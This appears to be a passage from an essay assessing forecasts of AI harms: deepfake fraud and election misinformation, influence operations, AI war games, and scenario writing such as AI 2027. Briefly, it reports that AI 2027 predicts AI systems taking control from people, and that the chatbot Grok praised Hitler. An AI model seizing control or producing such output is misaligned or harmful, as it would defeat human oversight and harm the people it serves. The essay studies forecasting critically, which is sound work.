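Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 78 is a suspiciously small number of cases for a year of elections around the world. The German Marshall Fund listed 133 over a slightly longer period, and the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, counted 215 incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan had also predicted that AI would not cause a flood of effective misinformation, so they were partly judging their own forecast. But even 215 incidents is far from a flood, and none of these counts shows that a deepfake decided an election.

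The best-known American case was a robocall in January 2024, in which a clone of President Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The magician who made the recording said it took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Hwang had expected the dangerous fakes to come from well-funded campaigns with their own tools, but this one was made with the kind of mass-market software he thought would matter less. Its effect on turnout is unknown.

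A play-money prediction market, *Will there be a major deepfake scandal*, at one point put the chance of such a scandal in the 2024 presidential campaign at 26%. Unlike most of the workshops, it set a threshold: the fake had to be an attempt to influence the election, reach at least 100,000 voters, and still convince many people after being debunked. People could still disagree about whether a fake met it. In July 2024 Elon Musk shared a parody that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, without its original parody label. It passed 100 million views, easily enough to meet the reach requirement, but nobody knows how many people believed it. The 26% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.07 if the answer is no and 0.55 if it is yes.

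By the 2026 midterms, AI had become a routine campaign tool. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-made advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) describes several of them, including one that showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton and another that showed the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed laughing at a card that read "Death to America".

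Spending rose more than 2,700-fold in two years, although the 2026 total includes harmless uses of AI and the tracker may have missed many advertisements in both cycles. The forecasters had mostly imagined foreign agents or anonymous hoaxers, and none of the six forecasts put much emphasis on campaigns openly paying to broadcast AI-made attacks.

The advertisements seem to have achieved little. After their party lost heavily in the election, Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, NPR). James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won his Senate race in Texas, but this is weak evidence because he might have won by more without the deepfakes.

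Researchers have been more cautious. Two weeks after the vote, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that fundamental questions remained about how reliable and effective AI is in elections. The expert meeting they described took place just before polling day, so it could not settle whether the advertisements had worked.

### Covert influence campaigns

A fake video of a national leader, like the one in the Oxford scenarios, appeared in March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It showed President Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender. The fake was crude, and Zelensky quickly posted a genuine video in reply.

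Written propaganda came closer to what the 2023 report had predicted. In October 2026 OpenAI exposed Russian and Iranian campaigns that had used ChatGPT. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The writing was good enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. Before language models, such a scheme would have needed several competent writers of English.

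A story can be published without persuading anyone. OpenAI reported that the Iranians' AI-written comments on social media drew little attention, while some of the Russian claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The company's first report of this kind, published in May 2024, described five campaigns and found that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience by using OpenAI's products.

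The 2023 report was right that AI would make propaganda cheaper to write, but only partly right that it would make propaganda harder to detect. AI can remove the spelling mistakes and repeated phrases that used to expose propagandists, but those who use a company's chatbot leave a record that the company can search. They can avoid this by running a model on their own computers, so the campaigns we know about may be the careless ones.

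### Hits, misses and false alarms

Most of these forecasts had no date by which the harm was expected, so the table has few false alarms. A harm counts as a hit if something recognisably like it happened, which is a generous standard. The misses listed for Bateman and Hwang are within the subjects they chose to cover.

| Forecast | Hits | Misses | False alarms | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
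| Brundage and colleagues: workshop and scenarios, 2018 | Fraud with imitated voices; fake video of a leader | Sexual deepfakes as a harm to the people shown | Tailored messages in swing districts by 2023, if the scenario counts as a prediction | Probabilities and scale |
| Wager, 2018 | None | None, as it covered one event | Viral political deepfake, for those who bet on it | Nothing |
| London workshop: group ranking, 2019 | Impersonation for fraud | Sexual deepfakes | None can be counted before 2034 | Probabilities and thresholds |
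| Bateman: scenarios compared with existing crime, 2020 | Fake video call; fabricated remarks; survival of older tricks | Romance fraud | None can be counted | Dates and probabilities |
| Hwang: one expert's analysis, 2020 | Cheap fakes still common in politics | Political fakes from mass-market tools | None can be counted | Dates and probabilities |
| Language-model report: workshop, 2023 | Cheaper propaganda from invented writers | Propagandists exposed by their AI supplier's records | None can be counted | Dates and thresholds |

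The wager is the only one of the six that anyone can score without dispute. It is also the least informative, because someone who knew the result in advance would have learned nothing about fraud, schools or any election after 2018.

Bateman's forecast looks the most useful. For each scenario he asked what criminals were already doing and whether a deepfake would pay better, so he didn't assume the new tool would replace all the old ones. But he wrote later than the Oxford and London groups, when there was already a fraud to study, and he chose a subject where criminals' motives are fairly easy to understand. One forecast per method is too few to separate the effect of the method from the effects of the forecaster, the subject and the date.

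The London ranking did well on its top crime and badly near the bottom. It rated forgery, such as passing off AI-made art or music as someone else's, as the least worrying crime. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a man with collecting more than $10 million in royalties by having automated accounts play hundreds of thousands of AI-made songs. This wasn't the kind of forgery the delegates had in mind, and the sum is small compared with all fraud, but the case shows that a tool can be useful for some kinds of deception even if it is useless for others.

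### Why the forecasters were wrong

One explanation is that the panels were following the news. During the London workshop, newspapers reported that OpenAI was withholding its text generator GPT-2, partly because it feared people would use it to spread misinformation, and the organisers cited the story as a sign that AI-written fake news was achievable. They admitted that worries about election interference had shaped the discussion, and warned that some of the delegates' concerns might prove "transient or parochial".

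This explains the attention to elections but not the neglect of sexual deepfakes, which had been widely reported a year earlier. The delegates seem to have been selective about which news they treated as a security problem. They came from fields such as policing, defence, finance and computer science, and someone who worked in a school or with victims of abuse might have given sexual deepfakes more attention.

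Kapoor and Narayanan offer a second explanation, that people worry too much about the supply of misinformation and too little about the demand for it. Partisans look for stories that fit what they already believe and will accept even a crude fake that does, while people on the other side will reject even a perfect one. Making a million more fakes therefore changes little, because they compete for the same people's attention.

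An experiment supports part of this argument. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) made deepfakes of politicians with help from a professional actor and found them about as credible as false stories told in text or audio. If video is no more convincing than text or audio, someone who wants to smear a candidate gains little from paying for a deepfake. The experiment did not measure whether the fakes changed votes, and they are several years less advanced than today's.

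The 2026 advertisements fit the argument too. Supply rose enormously, with no obvious effect on the results.

The argument fails for sexual deepfakes, because demand existed long before the technology and supply was the constraint. A teenager who wanted a fake nude picture of a classmate in 2015 needed photo-editing skill and several hours, and most who might have wanted one never tried. Once an app could make one in a minute, the number of victims rose quickly. Forecasters who discounted supply because of what they had learned from elections would have made the wrong prediction about deepfakes in schools.

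Fraud lies in between. Criminals could already impersonate a chief executive by email, so they did not need voice cloning, but it removed one of the victim's best defences, recognising the boss's voice.

For each harm, a forecaster could ask what currently stops people from causing it. A propagandist in 2019 already had plenty of ways to make a lie but struggled to get people to notice and believe it, and AI did little to change that. The schoolboy mostly lacked skill, which the app supplied. The London achievability scale came close to addressing this question, but it measured whether a crime was feasible rather than how many more people would commit it once it became easy. This explanation was easier to find in hindsight, and it still needs testing on a technology whose harms are not yet known.

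Hwang's mistake also came from assuming that detection would limit the damage, since he expected common fakes to be easy to detect. That is plausible for a political hoax on a platform that checks what people post, but detection does not help an employee on a private video call or a girl whose classmates pass her picture around by phone. That same year, Bateman distinguished fakes broadcast to the public from fakes sent privately to a few people, and warned that the private kind was getting too little attention.

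### Trust, and the effect of the warnings

The Oxford and London groups both expected deepfakes to make people doubt genuine recordings, and this may be their most important prediction. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd waiting for Kamala Harris was AI-generated. In a second part of their experiment, Barari and colleagues asked people to pick out the deepfakes from a set of videos, and participants often mistook a genuine video for a fake if it showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

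Measuring such an effect across a whole country is much harder. Trust in the news was falling before deepfakes existed, and there is no similar country without deepfakes to use as a comparison. Someone who dismisses a real video as fake today might have found another reason to reject it ten years ago.

Small effects on votes are just as hard to find. Suppose a deepfake raises one candidate's share of the vote by 0.1 percentage points, enough to decide a very close race. Researchers would need almost four million people in each group of a randomised trial to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. The lack of evidence that AI changed an election therefore counts much more against large effects than against small ones.

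Defenders of the early warnings can also reply that people acted on them. After the Biden robocall, US regulators declared AI-made voices in such calls illegal and fined the man responsible $6 million. Google and OpenAI limited what their chatbots would say about the 2024 US election. For the 2026 midterms, the leading AI companies set up election "war rooms" to watch for abuse. Newton (2026) reported on them on election day in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* and asked whether this old approach was working.

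There is some evidence against that reply, though it is hard to dismiss because a forecast that prompts prevention can look like a false alarm. If safeguards were the main reason for the quiet elections, fakes should have been hard to make, and they were not. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes a report in The Atlantic on tests in which several chatbots produced realistic pictures of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox. Ahmed, whose colleagues at the Brennan Center ran similar tests between February and August 2026, found that the chatbots argued against false claims about elections, but most could not recognise AI-made pictures or recordings, even ones they had made themselves.

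Warnings may have helped in less visible ways, for example by making voters and journalists more suspicious of shocking recordings released just before polling day. If so, part of the benefit came from weakening the trust that the Oxford and London groups feared would be lost.

Prevention came late for sexual deepfakes, which the forecasters had treated as a secondary harm. The United States had no federal law against publishing them until May 2025, more than seven years after the first ones appeared. Police and ministers who used the London ranking to decide what to prepare for would have found nothing in it about fake nude pictures, although ranking this harm higher might not have led to an earlier law.

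## Games and written scenarios about advanced AI

Researchers have run hundreds of games and exercises about advanced AI, although none of the six forecasts of synthetic media came from a war game. The games are mostly about how governments and companies would respond to powerful AI. Other people have written year-by-year stories about how AI might develop. These are easier to check against what happens because they describe what AI will be able to do and when.

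### Intelligence Rising

In the game Intelligence Rising, governments and technology companies race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Because teams compete, it works more like a war game, though *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) calls it a tabletop exercise.

In the basic version, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. In a turn, a team divides its research effort among AI projects and takes up to two other actions, such as signing a treaty, recruiting scientists or hacking a rival. Teams choose without knowing what the others are doing, and can keep some choices secret. A facilitator then works out all the results together, using judgement, dice and running scores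 for each team's budget and its military, cyber and "soft" power.

AI in the game develops along a technology tree, a chart showing which advances depend on others. The most powerful AI is at the fourth and last level. Before that level, new products create problems, such as disinformation, that players can try to address. When a team deploys the most powerful AI, a dice roll usually helps decide whether it is safe.

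Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. Outside conferences, a game usually had eight to 12 players. They came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and elsewhere. At least 39 of the games included people working or training in AI development or governance.

The games tended to unfold in much the same way. If companies published their research, they almost always ended up racing each other. Companies told governments that safety mattered, but put off their own safety work until near the end. In many games, teams stole AI models and research secrets. Governments reacted to problems after they arose instead of preparing for them, and some were still working on misinformation when companies were close to automating much of the economy. A global stability score started at 7 out of 10 and typically fell to 2 or 3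 by the fourth turn. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI.

No team delayed deploying the most powerful AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Some players paused development at an earlier stage, and this often prevented a catastrophe.

These findings rest on what the three facilitators remembered and wrote down. A colleague who had not run the games asked them to separately list answers to three broad questions, then led a session where they grouped the answers into themes. The facilitators first reread the forms they had filled in after games, but they had these for only 17 of the 43 games. They did not systematically code records of every game, so most patterns are described with words like "often" instead of a count. One exception is that in about a third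 of the most recent games, China took military action against Taiwan mainly to get its chip factories.

The facilitators also designed the game and wrote the study. They disclose this and say they regularly compared notes between games, so their three accounts are not independent. Dramatic games are easier to remember than dull ones, and without complete records nobody can tell how much that affected the list of patterns.

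### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND has adapted the "Day After" format of its 1995 cyber exercise to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Each exercise lasts two hours. In the American version, players act as senior officials, guided by someone playing the National Security Advisor. They discuss what a crisis means, consider options from their staffs and recommend a course of action to the president. The situation then changes in a second turn.

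Rich Girven, a member of the RAND team, said it had run 52 of these exercises by about October 2025, using nine scenarios. He put the total at more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at about 13 players per exercise. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* later gave the number of simulations as "hundreds".

Girven writes that "the goal is not prediction but preparedness". The exercises are meant to show which decisions officials might face and what they would need to make them.

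RAND publishes its findings by scenario. The first report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), covers six exercises in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for support. Players wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. Those who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American AI or hindering China's, while players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

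The players' recommendations therefore depended heavily on beliefs they may well have held before the game. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in ten exercises with 119 participants about the misuse of AI in biology. Players' advice depended on whether they thought AI transformed the biological threat or merely added to it. The exercises could not settle that question, because the scenario already included a pandemic caused by a virus that AI had helped to create.

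The most recent report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), draws on 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of a job faster than existing support could handle. Their agreement is unsurprising because the scenarios were about severe economic disruption.

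In July 2026, RAND published *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the ministers' own government had funded, to carry out cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. The government had some influence over FlowGPT's developer, but little over people who already had a copy of the other model.

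The officials argued about whether they were facing a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree in advance on what counts as one. They also found that national agencies had no basic assessment of how exposed essential services were to AI-enabled attacks. As with several of the gaps found in Crimson Contagion, a real ministry can check for both problems before a crisis, by finding out whether an agreed definition exists and by assessing its own systems.

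The officials' call for independent experts to test AI models deserves less weight as a finding. In the scenario, ministers had no reliable way to judge FlowGPT's risks and had to trust its developer, so the exercise practically guaranteed that they would ask for independent testing. The UK AI Security Institute, which does such testing itself, also helped develop the exercises. The recommendation may still be right, but it needs to be supported by evidence about what governments can test today.

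### When the rules produce the result

Governments act late in Intelligence Rising partly because of the game's rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed it so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. Each team also gets only two policy actions per two-year turn, so a president who uses one on winning the next election and the other on China has none left for regulating AI.

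Races in the game end badly partly because of how the dice work. When several teams deploy the most powerful AI in the last turn, each rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 70% with one system, 49% with two and 34% with three, even if the players are equally careful in all three cases. The game assumes that systems fail independently and that one failure is enough to cause a disaster, and the same pattern would hold in the real world only if both assumptions were true.

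The frequent breaking of agreements has a similar explanation. In some games, after the teams agree to limit AI, the facilitator secretly asks each one whether it will comply or cheat. If each of four teams has only a 20% chance of cheating, at least one will cheat in 59% of games. A report that defections are common could therefore describe games in which most teams complied. The question also reminds teams that they can cheat, though real governments already know this.

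The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, so that players would take rapid change seriously and the short timescale would keep world politics recognisable. To their "chagrin", real progress turned out to be closer to the game's pace than they had expected. That counts in favour of the technology tree, but it doesn't show that the players behaved like real presidents and chief executives.

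Many players already shared the designers' concerns. All five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on risks from AI, and other groups usually heard of the game by word of mouth. In almost every game, someone championed AI safety, and the facilitators suggest that this may sometimes have reflected the player's own views.

The players were also mostly from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. They portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, but this is no evidence about whether real Chinese leaders would be. Even American players found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties, which weakens the finding that international agreements suffered when a Republican replaced a Democrat. Gruetzemacher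 and colleagues see the wide variation in how people played Republican presidents as a sign of real uncertainty. That is plausible, but the variation could equally reflect how little some players knew about Republicans.

The choice of teams matters too. In early versions, players who neither did AI research nor had the power to regulate it rarely affected the outcome, so the designers focused on large companies and powerful governments. They later acknowledged that this left out the start-ups that produced many of the leading AI models. The game also has no team for the public. AI companies seem to take the public more seriously. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that leading companies have started running war games about a political backlash against them.

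The designers have reasonable replies to many of these criticisms. They built Intelligence Rising mainly to teach, and players can try any action they can describe, so the rules don't determine every outcome. Many of the players knew a lot about AI risk and still failed to avoid the traps, which suggests that knowing about a race isn't enough to stop one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list most of the biases described here and ask other teams to design and run their own games, so that people can compare the results. RAND can reply that an exercise about preparedness needs a crisis, even if that crisis is unlikely.

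These replies are a stronger defence of the games as training than of the advice drawn from them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend that governments examine early whether they might need to nationalise AI companies, partly because nationalisation helped in the game. That result is a guide to reality only if the facilitators judged the effects of nationalisation correctly.

Changing one rule at a time would show how much the rules matter. Gruetzemacher and colleagues already have some of the material for this test. In 2023 they added a "policy tree", based on research into how governments could regulate advanced AI, and they left the games that used it out of their study. If governments acted much earlier in those games, the usual delay probably came from players having to invent policies on the spot. If they acted just as late, competition or the shortage of actions would be a likelier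 cause.

### Comparing the games with 2026

Some patterns from Intelligence Rising resemble real events in 2026. In many games, the American government wanted technology companies to develop autonomous weapons. Some companies refused, and others agreed in return for money or favourable policies. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk and made a deal with OpenAI.

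Real thefts of AI technology also fit the game, though less closely. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing the company's AI secrets while he was working with Chinese firms. The next month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using thousands of fake accounts to question its models and training their own models on the answers. In the game, teams more often broke into a rival's computers and took the model. A company that had prepared only for a break-in would have missed customers who copied its model by collecting its answers.

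In the games, no team held back its most powerful AI at the end for safety reasons. Companies' behaviour has been more mixed. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software, and gave it first to organisations that could fix them. The comparison isn't exact, since restricting one model while continuing to build better ones is much easier than holding back the most powerful one at the end of a race.

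*Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*, which grades an influential 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, found in mid-2026 that national security agencies were playing a growing part in AI development, but that there was no formal government project to build AGI. In Intelligence Rising, nationalisation or a public-private partnership usually happened only late in the game, so the scorecard's finding neither confirms nor contradicts that pattern.

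Part of the Two Moonshots scenario also came true. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president said he personally agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. On one test of general problem-solving, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another that let it keep its reasoning between steps. RAND's designers had written a company's claim to have reached AGI into the scenario, so the players did not forecast it. But the players were right that a government would struggle to judge such a claim.

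These parallels are weak evidence, like the matches for earlier exercises. Companies stole secrets and argued with governments about weapons long before AI, and a list of 12 broad patterns will match some events in most years.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story describing each year from 2022 to 2026. He wrote an account of 2022 that seemed plausible to him, then continued from there to 2023, and so on. He later worked at OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

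An outside reader graded 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 for *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025). Nineteen were right, nine were partly right or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. The share that was completely right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on the task, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after talking to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo.

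Scott Alexander, who is not a neutral judge because he later worked with Kokotajlo on a sequel, writes in *Introducing AI 2027* that the story could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo about the whole story for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and found its accuracy frightening. The story correctly predicted AI models that write notes to themselves before answering, and groups of models that check one another's work. It also predicted a dispute between the United States and China over chips, but dated it two years after the real one began.

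Kokotajlo's predictions about society and factories were less accurate. He expected AI-written propaganda to become so effective that political and religious groups would retreat to separate versions of the internet. He told Collier that he had probably been wrong about this, though he thought the effect was hard to measure. He expected new factories to end the chip shortage by 2024, but construction ran late and the shortage continued. He also thought companies would create AI agents by training language models on games, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He underestimated how many people would use chatbots, although his story had hundreds of millions talking to them regularly by 2026.

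The outside grader also thought the technical claims were more accurate than the social ones. Wise found the same pattern in forecasts from 1890 to 1940, and the forecasters of synthetic media also worried too much about propaganda.

Kokotajlo sees stories as a complement to forecasts of single events. He admits a detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, but says writing one can expose gaps in a forecaster's thinking and raise new questions. While writing, for example, he began to wonder what chatbots would say about their own feelings, and whether companies would train them to give a particular answer. Companies have since taken quite different approaches.

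He also argues that people may find a possibility they had dismissed more plausible after working through each step. This change of mind may be justified, but it may also come from the conjunction effect that misled Tversky and Kahneman's analysts. If every step makes sense, the story is coherent, but to judge whether it is likely, the writer still has to estimate the chance of each step and consider other equally coherent stories.

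### "AI 2027"

The sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), appeared in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates programming and then AI research. AI becomes far more capable than people during 2027, and the story has two endings, one more hopeful than the other. Unlike RAND, the writers say that their goal is "predictive accuracy". They also drew on war games, so the story and the games are not independent evidence for a race with China, though both feature one.

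Many readers took 2027 as the date by which the writers expected AGI. In a note added that November, the writers explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster could give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI would probably arrive after 2029. A story has to use one date, so it can't show how uncertain the writer is about it.

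In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the first part of the story. The table gives four of their results.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading AI company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June | October |
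| OpenBrain's lead over its competitors | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

For each numerical prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the story. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, something the story placed 13 months after publication would take 20 months. They judged that most of the claims without numbers were on schedule.

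The 65% depends on how one combines the predictions. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, which made their own forecast look worse. They sensibly wanted to give less weight to computing power, which was the subject of seven of the 15 predictions and which they considered less important than what AI could do.

Other choices affect the grade just as much. The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 66% of the pace shown in a graph published with the story, but that graph contained an error, and the figure rises to 104% when a corrected version is used. The forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research also scored badly, partly because the forecasters had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025. The AI Futures Project has argued that this made the grade unfairly harsh. Perhaps it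 did, but overestimating the starting point was still a mistake, and it affected the forecast for every later date.

Some of the claims without numbers were vague or easy to get right. Lifland and Kokotajlo concede that a passage about how companies train AI models was already true when they published it. They also graded the size of the leading company's lead without naming the company, and one reader asked which one they thought was ahead. A single figure for pace makes sense only if events are following the story's path, faster or slower. If AI research turns out to be much harder to automate than programming, the later chapters may contain errors that changing the dates would not fix.

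The AI 2027 team still did fairly well on the speed of AI progress compared with other forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd acknowledges that his own forecasts were also too cautious.

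Most of the graded predictions concern test scores, money and computing power. One of the few about harmful behaviour was that AI systems in ordinary use would have no more unprovoked incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo list this as a possible counterexample to their prediction but are unsure whether it counts, because users had provoked some of the behaviour.

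The story's most serious prediction is that AI systems could take control from people. Faster progress would let people test this prediction sooner, but it would not make it more likely to be true. Participants in the *Roots of Disagreement* study largely agreed about future capabilities but still disagreed about catastrophe.

The team describes its next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay AI that far exceeds human abilities from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, until 2040. The scenario will not have failed as a forecast if governments ignore the recommendation. If they follow it, nobody will be able to observe what would have happened in 2030 without the delay.

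## Turning scenarios into probabilities

Governments that followed the advice in *AI 2040* would delay a valuable technology by ten years to avoid a disaster, but the scenario doesn't give the probability of that disaster. Most games about advanced AI don't give probabilities either. Some researchers distrust probabilities for events unlike anything that has happened before, while others have built procedures for estimating them.

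### Does an unprecedented harm have a probability?

*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper, examines "futurethink", its term for using fictional scenarios to predict how AI and other new technologies will affect security. Montgomery and Nelson understand the appeal of scenarios, because officials who think in probabilities tend to round small ones down to zero. Before September 2001, US agencies had warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but thought the plot too unlikely to act on. When data are missing, experts also fall back on mental shortcuts and can produce very precise but baseless estimates. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once gave a 90% chance that human-level AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, and later called the statement "complete gibberish".

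An alternative, which the sociologist Lee Clarke calls possibilistic thinking, is to focus on what an event would do and set aside how likely it is. In 2001, for example, an American exercise called Dark Winter simulated a smallpox attack. It showed that hospitals could not cope with a surge of patients and that state and federal officials would clash, which was useful to know whatever the chance of an attack.

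Possibilistic thinking has its own dangers, because people choose which possibilities to think about. Montgomery and Nelson cite the cognitive scientist Nancy Kanwisher, who found that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for one meant keeping weapons ready to launch within minutes, which made an accidental war more likely. After 2001, some American officials followed a "one percent doctrine", treating a threat with a 1% chance of being real as a certainty. Montgomery and Nelson blame this way of thinking for the fixation on Iraq's supposed weapons.

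They conclude that both approaches can be useful, and advise scenario writers to change as little about the world as they can. This keeps scenarios restrained but may be too strict for AI, because they would rule out scenarios that depend on machine-learning methods nobody has invented. In 2024, companies began to sell models that reason at length before answering. The rule would have excluded some of the training methods behind those models from scenarios written in 2020.

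The main argument for putting numbers on scenarios, made in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, is that people cannot weigh costs against benefits without them. Suppose nets for a prison cost £1 million and would prevent £20 million of harm if self-flying drones came. The nets are worth buying if the chance of the drones coming is above 5%. A prison service that refuses to name a probability and doesn't buy the nets is acting as if the chance were lower, unless it has a better use for the money. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) similarly argues that limits on AI should be quantitative so that people can tell when they are getting close to them.

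Montgomery and Nelson partly concede the point when they observe that leaving out probabilities doesn't stop people from treating some scenarios as likelier than others. When a number is stated, others can at least object to it. The number need not be precise. If every plausible estimate for the drones is above 5%, the service should buy the nets. But if estimates run from 0.1% to 30%, they don't show whether to buy them, and the service would do better to look for cheap precautions that help in any case.

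*The Role of Risk Modeling* examines five established industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and finds that all of them combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. According to the paper, AI developers probably cannot offer such guarantees yet, because they do not understand in detail how their systems work.

### Pricing an imagined disaster

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group should write the scenarios and another should put numbers on them. It divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. Writing a scenario turns an unimagined event into an imagined one, which analysts can then include in their estimates.

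The estimates borrow a simple model from insurance, in which disasters arrive at random at some average rate and each causes a loss:

Expected loss per year = events per year × average loss per event

If smugglers' drones cause a prison riot once every 50 years on average, and a riot costs £30 million, the expected loss is £600,000 a year. An analyst who looks only at past losses would leave this out, because no such riot has happened.

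Insurers already do part of this work for terrorism. The US Treasury sends them hypothetical attacks and asks how much they would lose in each. In one, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023 and releases radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about ten kilometres. The insurers estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate both the losses and the likelihood of an event, but the Treasury asks mainly about losses, so its exercise is a precedent for only the easier half of their proposal.

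In one procedure, an agency writes a scenario and sends it to a community of underwriters, who estimate how often it would occur and how large the loss would be. The agency combines these estimates with those for events that have happened, publishes the result and writes another scenario. Keeping the writers and underwriters separate should help when a scenario is implausible, since underwriters with no stake in it can give it a probability close to zero. But if they share the writer's alarm, one inflated estimate may persuade a regulator to ban a product.

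Separation makes the underwriters independent, but the scenario can still influence their estimates because they have to read it first. Experiments have shown that a vivid scenario can raise the probability a reader gives. One safeguard would be to show some underwriters only a one-line description of the event before they estimate its probability.

The underwriters also have to decide how broadly to define the event whose probability they are estimating, because the definition affects the estimate. The chance of a radioactive bomb on that corner of Atlanta at that hour is almost zero, but the chance of one somewhere in a large American city within ten years is higher. Carpenter and colleagues leave open which details of a scenario an estimate should depend on.

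They use their model to show that an analyst who does not speculate will underestimate the losses. But they measure the shortfall against the speculative estimate rather than the true losses. They also assume that underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. If the errors don't, adding a scenario can make the total less accurate. Suppose a danger's true expected loss is £1 million a year and the underwriters put it at £5 million. Leaving it out makes the total £1 million too low, while including it makes the total £4 million too high.

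Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Their model treats disasters as independent, but real attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new method. Published scenarios could give criminals ideas. Writers may keep returning to dramatic events, or to ones like those they have already imagined. Carpenter and colleagues think the best way to find out whether the procedure is useful is to try it.

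### What ten quiet years can show

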